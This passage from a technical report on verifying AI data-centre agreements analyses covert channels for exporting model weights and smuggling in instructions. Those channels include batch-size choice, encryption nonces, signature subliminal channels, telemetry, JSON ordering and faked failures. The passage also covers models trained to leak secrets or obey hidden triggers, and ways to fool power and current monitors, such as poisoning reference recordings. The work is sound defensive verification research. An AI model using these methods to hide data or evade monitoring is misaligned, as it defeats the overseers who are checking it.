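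Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, takes another approach, which is to leave the software as it is and record the conditions that affect rounding. When Cankaya ran models repeatedly under fixed conditions, the results were identical to the last bit. Different physical copies of the same chip also agreed. The operator would need to record five things:

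- the type of chip;
- the exact model weights, in the number format used;
- how the operator divides the model among chips;
- the software versions, including any custom code;
- the batch size at each step.

The first four rarely change while a model is running. The batch size does change, but recording it usually takes only one number per step. The verifier also needs the seed and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, to get identical tokens from identical scores.

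The approach fails if the software adds numbers in whatever order different parts of the chip finish. Cankaya found this in a few routines for models with heavily compressed weights, including the one used to run Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cankaya reports that such routines have become rare, so an agreement could ban them.

In some cases, recording the batch size is not enough. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but with one compressed number format, a text's result depended on the other texts in the batch. The operator would then have to record the whole batch.

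### Emulating the chip

A verifier can replay the work on the same type of chip, but it may not trust that chip or be able to buy it. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia GPU. Imitating one mathematical function required a 4 GB table of the chip's outputs.

The tests used Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, each made up mainly of an attention block and a feed-forward block. The emulator reproduced every intermediate value in the feed-forward block on four types of Nvidia GPU. It also matched all 71 million values in a test of the attention block with a 4,000-token text. It reproduced the whole model on an A100 chip, but only for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. On the newer H100, the emulator got about 38% of the values in one step wrong for a 100-token text, because Nvidia's software switched to a proprietary routine that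 the emulator does not cover. This problem did not occur with texts of 250 tokens or more.

The emulator is slow, but the verifier only needs to check a sample. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three high-end processors. Imitating the rounding would raise that at least tenfold, to about 30, which is still very few compared with the number in the data centre.

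The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Cankaya found that several of these models gave identical results on repeated runs, and expects the emulator could handle them without new kinds of calculation. The work also doesn't cover chips from other manufacturers.

Many companies speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested it. The verifier would have to replay the drafting too. Some versions of speculative decoding also accept any draft token that is likely enough, which gives the operator more choices.

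### The batch size as a free field

Even when the batch size is recorded, the operator still chooses it. An operator could pick a size that tips a near-tie between tokens towards the one it wants, report that size truthfully and pass an exact replay.

Suppose the cluster works as 25,000 groups of eight GPUs, each group takes 33 steps per second, and each can choose among 16 batch sizes (four bits) at every step. The choices could then carry at most

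25,000 × 33 × 4 bits ≈ 3.3 Mbit/s

The real figure would be lower, because many choices would not change any token, and the operator would have to repeat calculations to find one that did. But the upper limit is more than 600 times MIRI's ceiling, so an agreement would need a rule that fixes the batch size in advance.

Software that gives the same result for every batch size closes this channel, but it also removes evidence of hidden work. With ordinary software, an operator that secretly adds its own work to a batch may change the rounding of the declared answers, and exact replay would expose the difference. Cankaya points out that the verifier cannot detect the extra work this way if batch size doesn't affect the output. It would need another method, such as measuring how much computing the chips do.

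### Adding noise to the scores

As an alternative, Cankaya and colleagues suggest masking the rounding errors with random noise. The server would send the scores of about 50 likely tokens to the gateway, which would add the noise, pick a token and send its number back. The noise would be larger than the rounding errors but too small to affect the quality of the answer.

They estimate that the exchange would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to produce a token. It would add about 400 kB/s of traffic per GPU, or 640 Gbit/s for 200,000 GPUs. This roughly equals the cluster's entire external traffic when it answers requests at full capacity, though the work could be divided among many devices.

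This proposal has no published test. The gateway would stop the server from choosing tokens, but the server would still supply the scores. It could change them slightly to make one token a little more likely than another. The noise would slow this channel but not close it. The verifier would need replay to limit how far the server could shift the scores.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for near-ties, such as requiring the server to always pick the token that comes first in the alphabet. This removes the server's choice when two tokens are clearly close enough to count as a near-tie. In borderline cases, rounding would still decide whether the rule applies.

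### Images and training runs

None of these studies tested image generators. Exact replay should work for them in principle, because they also start from seeded random numbers and use similar arithmetic. Approximate replay would be much less effective than for text. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image contains about 3.1 million colour values. If the verifier ignored differences in the last bit of each value, one image could carry about 3.1 Mbit of hidden data, whereas a 500-token answer at 0.1 bits per token carries 50 bits.

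A sender could also hide data in the last digits of an embedding, because embedding models output the numbers directly. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) found that a chip made for small devices returned identical embeddings at every batch size, so exact checks are practical on that chip.

Training is harder to replay because some common training routines add numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable versions exist, and Cankaya reports that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable, though Cankaya's experiments covered only finished models. But a trained model is so large an output that if the verifier tolerated differences in the last bit of each weight, a 70-billion-parameter model could carry almost 9 GB of hidden data. An agreement could require repeatable training or stop newly trained models from leaving the site.

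### Models trained to leak

Even exact replay shows only that the declared model wrote the text. Rinberg and colleagues say their method does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. A model can also be built to leak other secrets. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes how fine-tuning can teach a model to take confidential information from its prompts and hide it in ordinary-looking answers. Replay would reproduce those answers exactly, including the hidden data, so it would not flag them.

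This matters more under an agreement than when a company is protecting its own systems, because the suspected party trains the model. *Now You (Still) See Me* suggests looking for signs of the secret in the model's internal calculations, where it may be easier to detect than in the model's text. The verifier would therefore have to examine the model itself before approving it.

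## What can hide in encryption, telemetry and faked failures?

The verifier can check a model's answers by recomputing them. But a data centre also sends out digital signatures, timestamps, temperature readings and error messages, and the verifier can't check these by rerunning the model. The point where an answer breaks off can also carry a message.

### Random numbers in encryption

If a server encrypted the same sentence twice in the same way, an eavesdropper would see two identical encrypted messages and learn that the server had repeated itself. Many systems prevent this by mixing in a fresh number, often random, called a nonce. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, also has each side send 32 random bytes at the start of a connection. If a server replaced those bytes with encrypted data, nobody without the key could tell the difference. The server could send 256 hidden bits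 per connection this way, or 256 kbit/s at 1,000 connections a second.

*Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) cites earlier work by Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, who showed that sabotaged software can leak data this way through TLS and SSH, the usual protocol for administering remote machines. They recommended encryption that leaves the sender no choice, for example by numbering the nonces in sequence.

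### Simmons's subliminal channel

The authenticated messages in Simmons's arms-control problem offer a similar channel. The country hosting the sensors would have a key to decrypt each message and confirm that it held only the agreed data.

In Simmons's simplest example, the sender secretly has two encryption keys instead of one. Each key turns the same message into a different ciphertext, but both ciphertexts decrypt correctly. The sender uses the first key to signal a zero and the second to signal a one. The host decrypts the message and finds nothing wrong, while an accomplice works out which key the sender used.

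Digital signatures have room for much more. In a scheme called ElGamal, the signer has a permanent secret u and picks a new random number r for each message m. It computes a number x from r, then finds the y that satisfies

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

where p is a public prime number and "mod p − 1" means keeping only the remainder after division by p − 1. The signature consists of x and y, and anyone can check it with the signer's public key. An accomplice who knows u can also solve the equation for r, so the signer can use r as the hidden message.

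For example, let p be 23, so the equation for y uses remainders after division by 22. The secret u is 7, the open message is 17 and the hidden message r is 3. With 5 as the scheme's public base, x is 10. The value of y must be 19, because 7 × 10 + 3 × 19 = 127, which leaves a remainder of 17. The accomplice recovers r = 3 by solving 17 = 70 + 19r, where both sides need only have the same remainder after division by 22. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

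*Eliminating Broadband Covert Channels in DSA-Like Signatures* (Fionov and Klevtsov, 2021) puts the capacity of such channels at between several bits and about 256 bits per signature. A server that signs 1,000 new connections a second could therefore leak up to 256 kbit/s, about 50 times MIRI's example ceiling. To read the largest of these channels, the accomplice needs the signing key, which would be a serious obstacle for an outside spy but not for the operator's own colleagues. An agreement could require a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, so that the signer can't hide data in the choice of signature.

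### Reverse firewalls

Where a protocol does need random numbers, a device on the link can change them. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz call it a cryptographic reverse firewall, because it protects against the machine inside instead of attackers outside. It must keep the protocol working, preserve its security, and stop a compromised machine from leaking information. It has no access to the machine's secrets. Several firewalls can be connected in series, and the protection holds if any one of them works correctly, which is useful when two rivals each trust only their own equipment.

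In a common method of agreeing on a key, for example, the inside machine picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, where g is a public number. The outside machine picks b and sends gᵇ. Each raises the value it receives to its own secret power, so both arrive at gᵃᵇ. A firewall can pick a random number f and raise both values to the power f as they pass. Both machines then arrive at gᵃᵇᶠ, so they still share a key, but the inside machine no longer controls the value that leaves the building.

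Standard TLS would reject this change, because the server signs the values it exchanges. The operator would need protocols designed for a reverse firewall. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz show how to convert any protocol so that a firewall can stop leaks to an eavesdropper. In a data centre, however, the accomplice may be at the other end of the connection, which is harder to defend against. They also prove that a firewall cannot close every channel in a protocol meant to carry a message of the sender's choice, and their model does not cover timing.

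*Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen) notes that research on reverse firewalls typically assumes the compromised machine keeps the protocol working. A prover might instead break connections on purpose and use the failures as signals.

### Monitoring encrypted traffic

The simplest option is to put the gateway behind the front-end server, where the traffic is already in plain text, as Cankaya and colleagues do. A machine outside the boundary, with no access to the secrets inside, then generates the random numbers used in the encryption. This requires the links behind the front-end server to be unencrypted, which according to Cankaya is already normal for most leading AI systems, including those built on Google's and Amazon's chips.

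If the traffic has to stay encrypted, the gateway can hash the ciphertext while the prover stores the keys. The sealed facility can then decrypt the traffic once those keys are no longer in use. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) explains that a full TLS handshake creates a new shared secret, while a resumed connection reuses material from an earlier one. So the prover would also need to record which connections share keys. The secrets need little storage, less than 3 GB a day at 32 bytes per connection and 1,000 connections a second.

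This check comes too late to stop a short message. It also shows what the prover encrypted, but not why the prover chose a particular key. If the prover can choose any 256-bit key and an accomplice at the other end learns it, the key can carry 256 hidden bits.

The third option is for the prover and the verifier to generate the keys jointly, which removes that choice. A fixed public rule would also remove it, but outsiders could then predict the keys. With joint generation, however, the verifier may also learn the keys. The gateway gives the verifier only hashes of the traffic, but if the verifier's intelligence agency intercepted the traffic itself outside the building, it could use the keys to read everything.

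### Hardware that hides its keys

Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. Cloud companies use this feature to assure customers that staff cannot read their data. The hardware creates the encryption keys and may delete them when the session ends. If it does, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them, so even a willing prover could not decrypt the recorded traffic for the verifier.

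Cankaya suggests leaving the monitored links unencrypted, or having the gateway decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, though the gateway option adds complexity and some delay. The protected area could also run the compliance checks itself, but then both governments would have to trust the company that made the chip. Cankaya argues that customers would lose little from unencrypted links, since the gateway records everything that leaves, and those records could expose an operator that steals data. This protects customers less than encryption would, because it reveals a theft afterwards instead of preventing it. The conflict between encryption and monitoring may grow, as Nvidia plans to encrypt traffic across its processors and the links between them.

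### Telemetry and administrator sessions

Data centres also send out telemetry, which is automatic reporting on the condition of the equipment. The verifier cannot recompute a chip's temperature from last month, so the prover can choose any plausible value. Cankaya gives a simple rule for all such free fields:

capacity = free bits per event × events per second

For example, suppose every chatbot answer carries a random 128-bit identifier. At 10,000 requests a second, Cankaya's assumption for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the identifiers could carry

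128 bits × 10,000 per second = 1.28 Mbit/s

which is enough to export a 70 GB model in five days. Precise timestamps have the same weakness. If the verifier knows when an answer left to within a millisecond but the timestamp counts nanoseconds, a million values are plausible and each timestamp can carry about 20 bits. The operator could avoid both channels by having the front-end server, outside the gateway, add the identifiers and timestamps.

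Telemetry has to come from inside the data centre. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault-finding tool at Meta that collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. The table shows what would happen if a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sent out temperatures this often, assuming any value within a 16-degree range is plausible.

| What the site reports | Free bits per reading | Capacity |
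|---|---|---|
| Every GPU, every 10 seconds, to 0.1 °C | 7.3 | 73 kbit/s |
| The same, rounded to 1 °C | 4 | 40 kbit/s |
| Every GPU, once an hour, rounded to 1 °C | 4 | 111 bit/s |
| One average per 1,000 GPUs, once an hour, rounded to 1 °C | 4 | 0.1 bit/s |

Rounding telemetry readings reduces the capacity of a covert channel less than sending them less often. Making the readings ten times coarser removes only about three bits from each, while sending a tenth as many cuts the capacity tenfold. Engineers can still use detailed readings inside the building.

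Administrators who log in from outside receive both predictable and unpredictable data. Cankaya expects that the verifier could replay many of their commands, given the inputs and the declared state of the cluster. The verifier could not reproduce a log full of precise times and memory readings. An agreement could limit administrators to approved commands and short summaries, and cap how much they can download. The gateway's hashes would then let the verifier check for excess data, but not for a message hidden in data that stays under the cap.

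### Canonical formats

Even when the verifier knows every value in a message, the sender may be able to hide data in how the message is written. Many services use JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data. A typical streamed answer wraps each token in JSON with six main fields, including the identifier, the time and the name of the model. The fields mean the same in any order, and six fields have 720 possible orders, so the choice of order can carry about 9.5 bits per token. At 200 million tokens a second, the order alone could carry 1.9 Gbit/s.

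A canonical format allows only one way to write the same data. The standard RFC 8785 does this for JSON by removing optional spaces, sorting the fields and fixing how to write each number. It was designed to make digital signatures reliable, since a signature fails if even one space changes. It does not sort the items in a list, so an agreement would also have to fix the order of, say, temperature readings. It also cannot restrict the values of those readings.

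Making messages predictable can also let the verifier recover their contents from hashes. If each hash covers one token in a known template, the verifier can hash every token in the vocabulary and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest hashing many tokens or packets together, so that there are too many combinations to try.

### Faked failures

An operator can also signal by cutting an answer short and blaming a fault. If answers can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the stopping point can carry about 13 bits (log₂ 8,000).

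To estimate how often this could happen without arousing suspicion, Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, published in 2024. That run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would then have about 96 failures a day:

96 failures × 13 bits ≈ 1.2 kbit a day

A 70 GB model would take over a million years to export at that rate, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about five hours.

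Newer data from training runs shows failure rates of the same order or somewhat higher. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. New hardware is less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) reports an average of 5.52 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 recently introduced AI chips.

Cankaya and colleagues found no comparable data for inference. *LUMEN* (2026) notes that inference clusters use the same hardware as training clusters and so have the same hardware faults. Software also fails. *RTP-LLM* (2026), which describes Alibaba's system for running models, reports that fewer than 0.01% of requests failed on nearly all days in the later part of an 80-day period. The main causes were lost connections, timeouts, execution errors and a lack of memory.

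| Basis for the estimate | Failures a day at 200,000 GPUs | Hidden data a day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training | 96 | 1.2 kbit |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 160 | 2.1 kbit |
| *SIGMA* | up to 690 | 9 kbit |
| *RTP-LLM*, if 0.01% of requests fail | 173,000 | 2.2 Mbit |

The last row assumes 20,000 requests a second, twice Cankaya's figure for a cluster half the size. It gives about 26 bit/s, which is some 1,800 times the original estimate and enough to send an encryption key in ten seconds. Some requests fail before the answer begins, which would lower the figure. But the operator can also choose which request fails, and choosing one out of 10,000 conveys another 13 bits, which would double the total.

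### Screening and false failures

The verifier can count unfinished answers from the gateway's records without relying on the prover's reports, so a sudden rise would be noticeable. A sender that keeps failures within the normal rate is harder to catch, and the prover could inflate that rate by faking failures from the first day.

Investigating individual faults is slow. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes many failures with no clear cause, such as jobs that hang or chips that silently give wrong results. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents at Microsoft and traced about 60% to the software that runs the models. About 40% of these software incidents were timeouts, which may leave no broken part to inspect. But genuine faults form patterns. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions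 from numerical errors to just seven machines, so a verifier could be suspicious of similar failures scattered evenly across a cluster.

Cankaya and colleagues also suggest that the gateway interrupt some answers at random. An accomplice could not tell these interruptions from the failures the operator uses as signals. The operator could respond with an error-correcting code, so the interruptions would slow the channel without closing it. Some users would also lose their answers.

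Finishing the interrupted answers may be a better remedy. *LUMEN* describes systems that rerun a failed request on another machine or resume it from a saved copy of its progress. If the gateway released only complete answers, the operator could no longer choose where to cut one off. The operator could still choose which requests fail altogether, but automatic reruns should make such failures rare, so the verifier could set a much lower limit on them.

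## Can hidden instructions come in, and what would catch the job they start?

The verifier can check an answer by recomputing it from the prompt, but it can't recompute the prompt itself, because users can type whatever they like and attach photographs, recordings, spreadsheets and code. An accomplice outside the building can pose as a user and send a prompt that hides a message for software inside. The gateway will hash that prompt correctly and the replay will match, because neither check tests for hidden messages.

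Incoming traffic can also carry a lot of hidden data. Cankaya estimates from DeepSeek's published figures that a group of 256 GPUs answering requests takes in about 1.8 MB of text per second. For 200,000 GPUs, that is about 11 Gbit/s. If a thousandth of it were hidden data, a 70 GB model could arrive in about 14 hours. Instructions need far less room, since a page of text fits in one prompt. If the code for a hidden job is already in the data centre, a single agreed word could start it.

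### Why the gateway leaves inputs alone

The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues cleans the headers and timing of incoming packets but does not change their content. It is meant to stop the results of a secret job from leaving, on the reasoning that a computation is of little use if nobody outside can read the result. Outgoing data is also easier to check. Under Cankaya's rule, the verifier must be able to explain everything that leaves using what came in and the declared state of the cluster. No similar rule exists for incoming data.

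Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a gap, since a hidden job's result may be small enough to send through the slow channels that remain. They suggest studying which harmful jobs produce such small results before deciding whether to clean inputs as well.

### Rewriting text, images and audio

A gateway could reword prompts and slightly alter images while keeping their meaning. Cankaya and colleagues mention this but leave it to future work because it might make the service worse.

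*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes the closest working system, which removes hidden data from an AI agent's outgoing messages. (An agent is a model that can act by itself, for example by sending messages.) Text passes through ten stages. The early stages delete invisible characters, replace look-alike letters from other alphabets and put JSON fields in a fixed order, without losing anything a reader would notice. Later stages replace synonyms and contractions with a standard choice, and a language model can rephrase the whole message.

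In images, the software rounds each red, green and blue value from 256 possible levels to 64, which destroys data in the two lowest bits. In audio, it removes ultrasonic frequencies and very faint sounds. Metere argues that no program can reliably tell data converted into audible tones from real speech or music, so the software scrambles all images and audio unless a trusted program, such as a chart generator, has signed them. Under an agreement, the prover might control the signing programs, and ordinary users' photographs would have no signature.

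Metere tested the software against fifteen ways of hiding data and measured how much data a receiver could still recover. The amount was zero for every method except one, which uses the average brightness of each image. A sender can make some images in a series slightly lighter and others slightly darker, and the software cannot remove this signal without ruining the images. It can only limit the signal by rounding the brightness to a small number of levels. With 16 levels, for example, each image could still carry four bits.

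Other encoders might work even though these scored zero. A sender who changed a colour by a full step on the 64-level scale could get data past the rounding, although the change would be easier to see.

### What input rewriting would cost

Some requests depend on the exact input. A user who asks a chatbot to proofread a letter needs it to read the original mistakes, and a programmer looking for a bug needs the original code. Rounding the colours in a medical scan could remove a faint detail. An agreement could exempt such files, but an accomplice would then hide data in them.

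Rewriting prompts would also take a lot of computing. The 256 GPUs in Cankaya's example process about 440,000 input tokens per second and generate about 385,000 output tokens. Rewriting every prompt with a model of the same size would more than double the amount of text to generate. Using a smaller model would take less computing, as would skipping repeated text, which DeepSeek's figure for input tokens includes.

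Even perfect rewriting of prompts has to preserve their meaning, so an accomplice can use the meaning as a code. Suppose each prompt asks about one of 1,024 agreed topics. The choice of topic carries 10 bits, so 100 prompts a second carry 1 kbit/s. At that rate, a 70 GB model would take about 18 years to send, but a page of instructions would take 24 seconds. Input rewriting could therefore keep out models and large datasets, but not instructions.

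### The three steps of a hidden job

Cankaya divides an attack on the monitoring into three steps. The operator has to get instructions in, run the job without leaving evidence, and get the results out. Instructions could arrive in prompts, uploaded files, administrators' sessions or the timing of packets. If the job uses an undeclared model, the operator must also get that model past any monitoring of the storage system.

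Short instructions and answers can get past the gateway, so the verifier depends on the middle step to catch small jobs. Cankaya and colleagues say this needs additional checks inside the data centre.

### Taps on storage and internal links

Storage is the easier place to start. Taps between the chips and the storage system could hash everything that passes, revealing which models the chips load, which datasets they read and when they save a partly trained model. Cankaya estimates the cost at 0.3–0.5% of the data centre's total. Storage traffic comes in bursts (in one DeepSeek system, it peaked at about 40 GB/s and averaged 3 GB/s), so several groups of chips could share hashing equipment.

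Storage taps would make it harder to run an undeclared model, but they would not reveal extra use of a declared one, since the chips have already loaded it. They might also miss an undeclared model that arrived through the external link, because it could stay in the chips' memory and never reach storage.

The links between chips carry too much data to record in full. In Cankaya's example, the links connecting one group of 256 GPUs to other groups can carry about 205 Tbit/s. Cankaya proposes putting an optical splitter on every fibre and using a switch to connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to the recording equipment. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would produce about 20 Gbit/s and cost roughly $25,000 per group, or 0.2% of the hardware's price.

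Such a small sample can be enough because the operator cannot predict which fibre the switch will select, and the verifier can identify a training step from a single captured set of its gradients. The operator would label each transfer with its job and training step, and the verifier would replay part of that job to see whether the data matches. If a hidden job accounts for 1% of the transfers, 300 random samples have about a 95% chance of including at least one transfer from that job.

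All of these costs are estimates. The splitters take 5–10% of the light, and some links have little light to spare. Cankaya uses measurements from Meta's data centres to argue that even a small loss of light would noticeably increase link failures, which can interrupt a training run. Supply is another obstacle. At one switch per 256 chips, the world's stock of about 15 million H100-equivalents would need nearly 59,000 optical switches, but manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya therefore expects taps on the external links to come first, followed by storage taps within months and internal taps over several years.

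### Why copper racks are hard to tap

Optical splitters work only on fibre, and the fastest links are increasingly copper. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack with copper cables, and the planned NVL576 will connect 576. As racks grow, more of a job's internal traffic stays on copper. The NVL576 is expected to have about 150 TB of fast memory, enough for about 2,000 copies of a 70 GB model. A job that fits in one rack doesn't need to send anything over the fibres between racks.

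A tap on a copper cable has to read the electrical signal and resend it. Cankaya describes two ways to do this. The company that makes the rack's internal switches could redesign them to copy some of the traffic, or the operator could install signal boosters that also produce a copy. Each booster would add at least 60 nanoseconds of delay. Both approaches need the manufacturers' cooperation and at least a year of preparation.

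Google's systems have a similar blind spot even though they use fibre. The fibres inside a pod carry light in both directions at once, which makes them hard to split. A pod can contain more than 9,000 of Google's AI chips, and Cankaya notes that an entire leading training run could take place inside one pod without its traffic crossing a tap between pods.

### Accounting for computing time

A verifier that cannot inspect the traffic inside a rack could try to account for the chips' time. In the working paper, Cankaya suggests simulating how much computing and memory the declared work should have used and comparing this with what the chips produced. Work on this method is still unpublished. Data centres legitimately have spare capacity when demand is low, so the verifier also needs evidence that apparently idle chips were really idle.

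A power meter outside the chips could provide some evidence of hidden computing, because every calculation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing such a meter could not rule out. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers that take more energy to process. An operator can therefore do the declared work with low-energy operations and use the energy saved for hidden work.

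The hidden work has to fit within both the unexplained energy and the chip's spare time:

β = min[ h(r₁ − r₂)/r₃ + b, (1 − h)γ ]

Here β is the hidden work as a fraction of what the chip could do if it ran the declared type of work at full speed throughout. The declared work uses a share h of that capacity. The highest and lowest plausible values for the energy a declared operation uses are r₁ and r₂, and r₃ is the energy a hidden operation uses. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and γ is how many times faster the hidden type of operation runs than the declared type.

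For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work, Kimpson and colleagues measured r₁ = 2.19, r₂ = 1.10 and r₃ = 0.51 picojoules. Their figures also give b ≈ 0.26 and γ = 2. The worst case is h = 0.42:

energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

spare time: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The result can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It is an upper limit that a real operator might not reach, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that would hide at least 0.41. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence. If the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the agreement imposes further restrictions, the limit falls to as little as 0.059. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, that is still the work of 5,900 GPUs.

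### Memory challenges and wipes

A hidden job also needs memory, so a verifier can look for it with a memory challenge, which Cankaya treats as an optional addition to the taps. The verifier asks a machine for a random piece of data it is supposed to hold in memory and times the reply. A machine can read its own main memory in about 0.1 microseconds, but fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds. A late reply suggests that the data was somewhere else, perhaps because something undeclared was using the space.

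A memory wipe extends this idea. The verifier fills all the memory with random data, which the machine cannot compress, and then asks for random pieces of it. If the machine answers every request correctly and on time, it has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their solid-state drives would take hours. The servers cannot do other work during a wipe.

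Wipes would be most useful combined with limits on incoming data. An operator that had smuggled in an undeclared model would have to smuggle it in again after each wipe, which could take years if the incoming channel were slow enough. But the operator would reload its declared models straight away, so a wipe would not prevent their misuse.

The method is also unproven. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's, and most existing methods need a probe very close to the memory. Drives may also have spare capacity that the verifier cannot erase.

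### Recognising a job by its current

A chip's total energy use roughly shows how much work it has done, and rapid changes in its electric current can show what kind of work it is. Training updates the model's weights, and this step causes a brief dip in power that does not occur when the model answers requests.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU to identify the type of work it was running. The verifier would own the coil, so the operator could not simply report false readings, as it could with the chip's own sensors. A program that learned from labelled recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered.

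Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways and tested the program on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which trains a small set of add-on weights and mixes the updates with ordinary inference, only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised that rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. However, an operator may still invent a disguise that the verifier did not anticipate.

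Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoids this by teaching the program only what permitted work looks like. Anything else sets off an alarm. The study, published in November 2026, used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Kimpson disguised training in five ways:

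- alternating it with inference;
- running it alongside inference, in the capacity that inference left spare;
- varying the timing of the training steps;
- padding the training;
- lowering the chip's power limit.

The program examined the current in five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9% of those that contained training, including training under every disguise tested. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. These periods lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, and in 47 of them the alarm was already on when the training began. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

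### When the reference recording is wrong

The check depends on a good recording of permitted work, which Kimpson divides into two parts. Kimpson uses the first part to teach the program what permitted work looks like, and the second to set the alarm threshold at a level that 5% of that part's windows exceed. Mistakes or cheating in either part can ruin the check.

| Reference recording | Hidden training | Permitted work |
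|---|---|---|
| Complete | Detects all 188 periods | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Idle time missing from both parts | Alarm already on for 164 of 188 periods | Alarm on for 99.97% of idle time |
| Idle time only in the part that sets the threshold | Misses all 188 periods | No alarms |
| 18 training windows added to the 340 that set the threshold | Misses one disguised run completely | Fewer windows flagged |

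If idle time is missing from both parts, the alarm is almost always on, so the verifier knows that something is wrong. The last two failures give no such warning. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 makes training about 5% of the total, which raises the threshold to a level typical of training. An operator could do this by running about 90 seconds of training while the verifier makes the recording. Corrupting the first part also works, since the program stopped flagging full training when it made up 7% of that part.

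The verifier can test the monitor by running some training and checking that the alarm goes off. This would expose the failure caused by misplaced idle time, since that monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It would not expose the 18 added windows, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training even though it missed a run that shared the chip with inference. The test run therefore has to resemble disguised training, which brings back some of the guesswork Kimpson's method was meant to avoid. The verifier should also supervise the recording and spread it over several days, because a monitor with a reference from one short session wrongly flagged 29% of the answer-writing recorded on other days.

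The results come from one chip and one small model, and the disguises were not designed to defeat this program. Kimpson did not test the mixture of small updates and inference that was hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp to detect. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, so the verifier would need a stricter rule or a way to combine evidence from many chips.

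### Which hidden jobs would escape

A large training run spread over many racks would be the hardest job to hide, because its gradients would keep crossing links that the verifier can sample. Training inside a single copper-wired rack would avoid those links, so the verifier would have to rely mainly on measuring the supply current, a method nobody has tested on a whole rack.

Extra use of a declared model is harder still to detect. The model is already in memory, so storage taps and memory wipes would not help. The chip's electrical current would probably look normal too, because the chip would be doing the same kind of work as it does for honest users. The remaining checks are accounting for computing time and exact replay, which can reveal extra work if that work changes the rounding of declared answers. Suppose the verifier could account for all but 5.9% of the computing in a cluster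 that produces 100 million tokens per second. If output scales with computing, the operator could still generate nearly 6 million hidden tokens per second and send out only a short conclusion.

An operator could train a model to do forbidden work whenever an ordinary-looking prompt contains a hidden instruction, just as it could train one to leak secrets in its answers. This work would involve no undeclared computing, so exact replay would not expose the model, and checks on traffic, memory and power would find nothing unusual. Cankaya lists detecting this kind of hidden behaviour as an open problem and asks whether random probing could at least make such a model too risky to use.

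## How could two rivals trust the device that cleans the traffic?

All the checks on outside traffic depend on the gateway that cleans and hashes it, so the verifier has to be sure that the prover has not tampered with the gateway. The gateway also handles every prompt and answer in plain text, so the prover worries that a rival government could use it to steal them.

### The missile-counting scheme

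Arms-control designers faced this problem in the 1970s. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman nuclear missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each report needed a digital signature that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could also carry hidden data.

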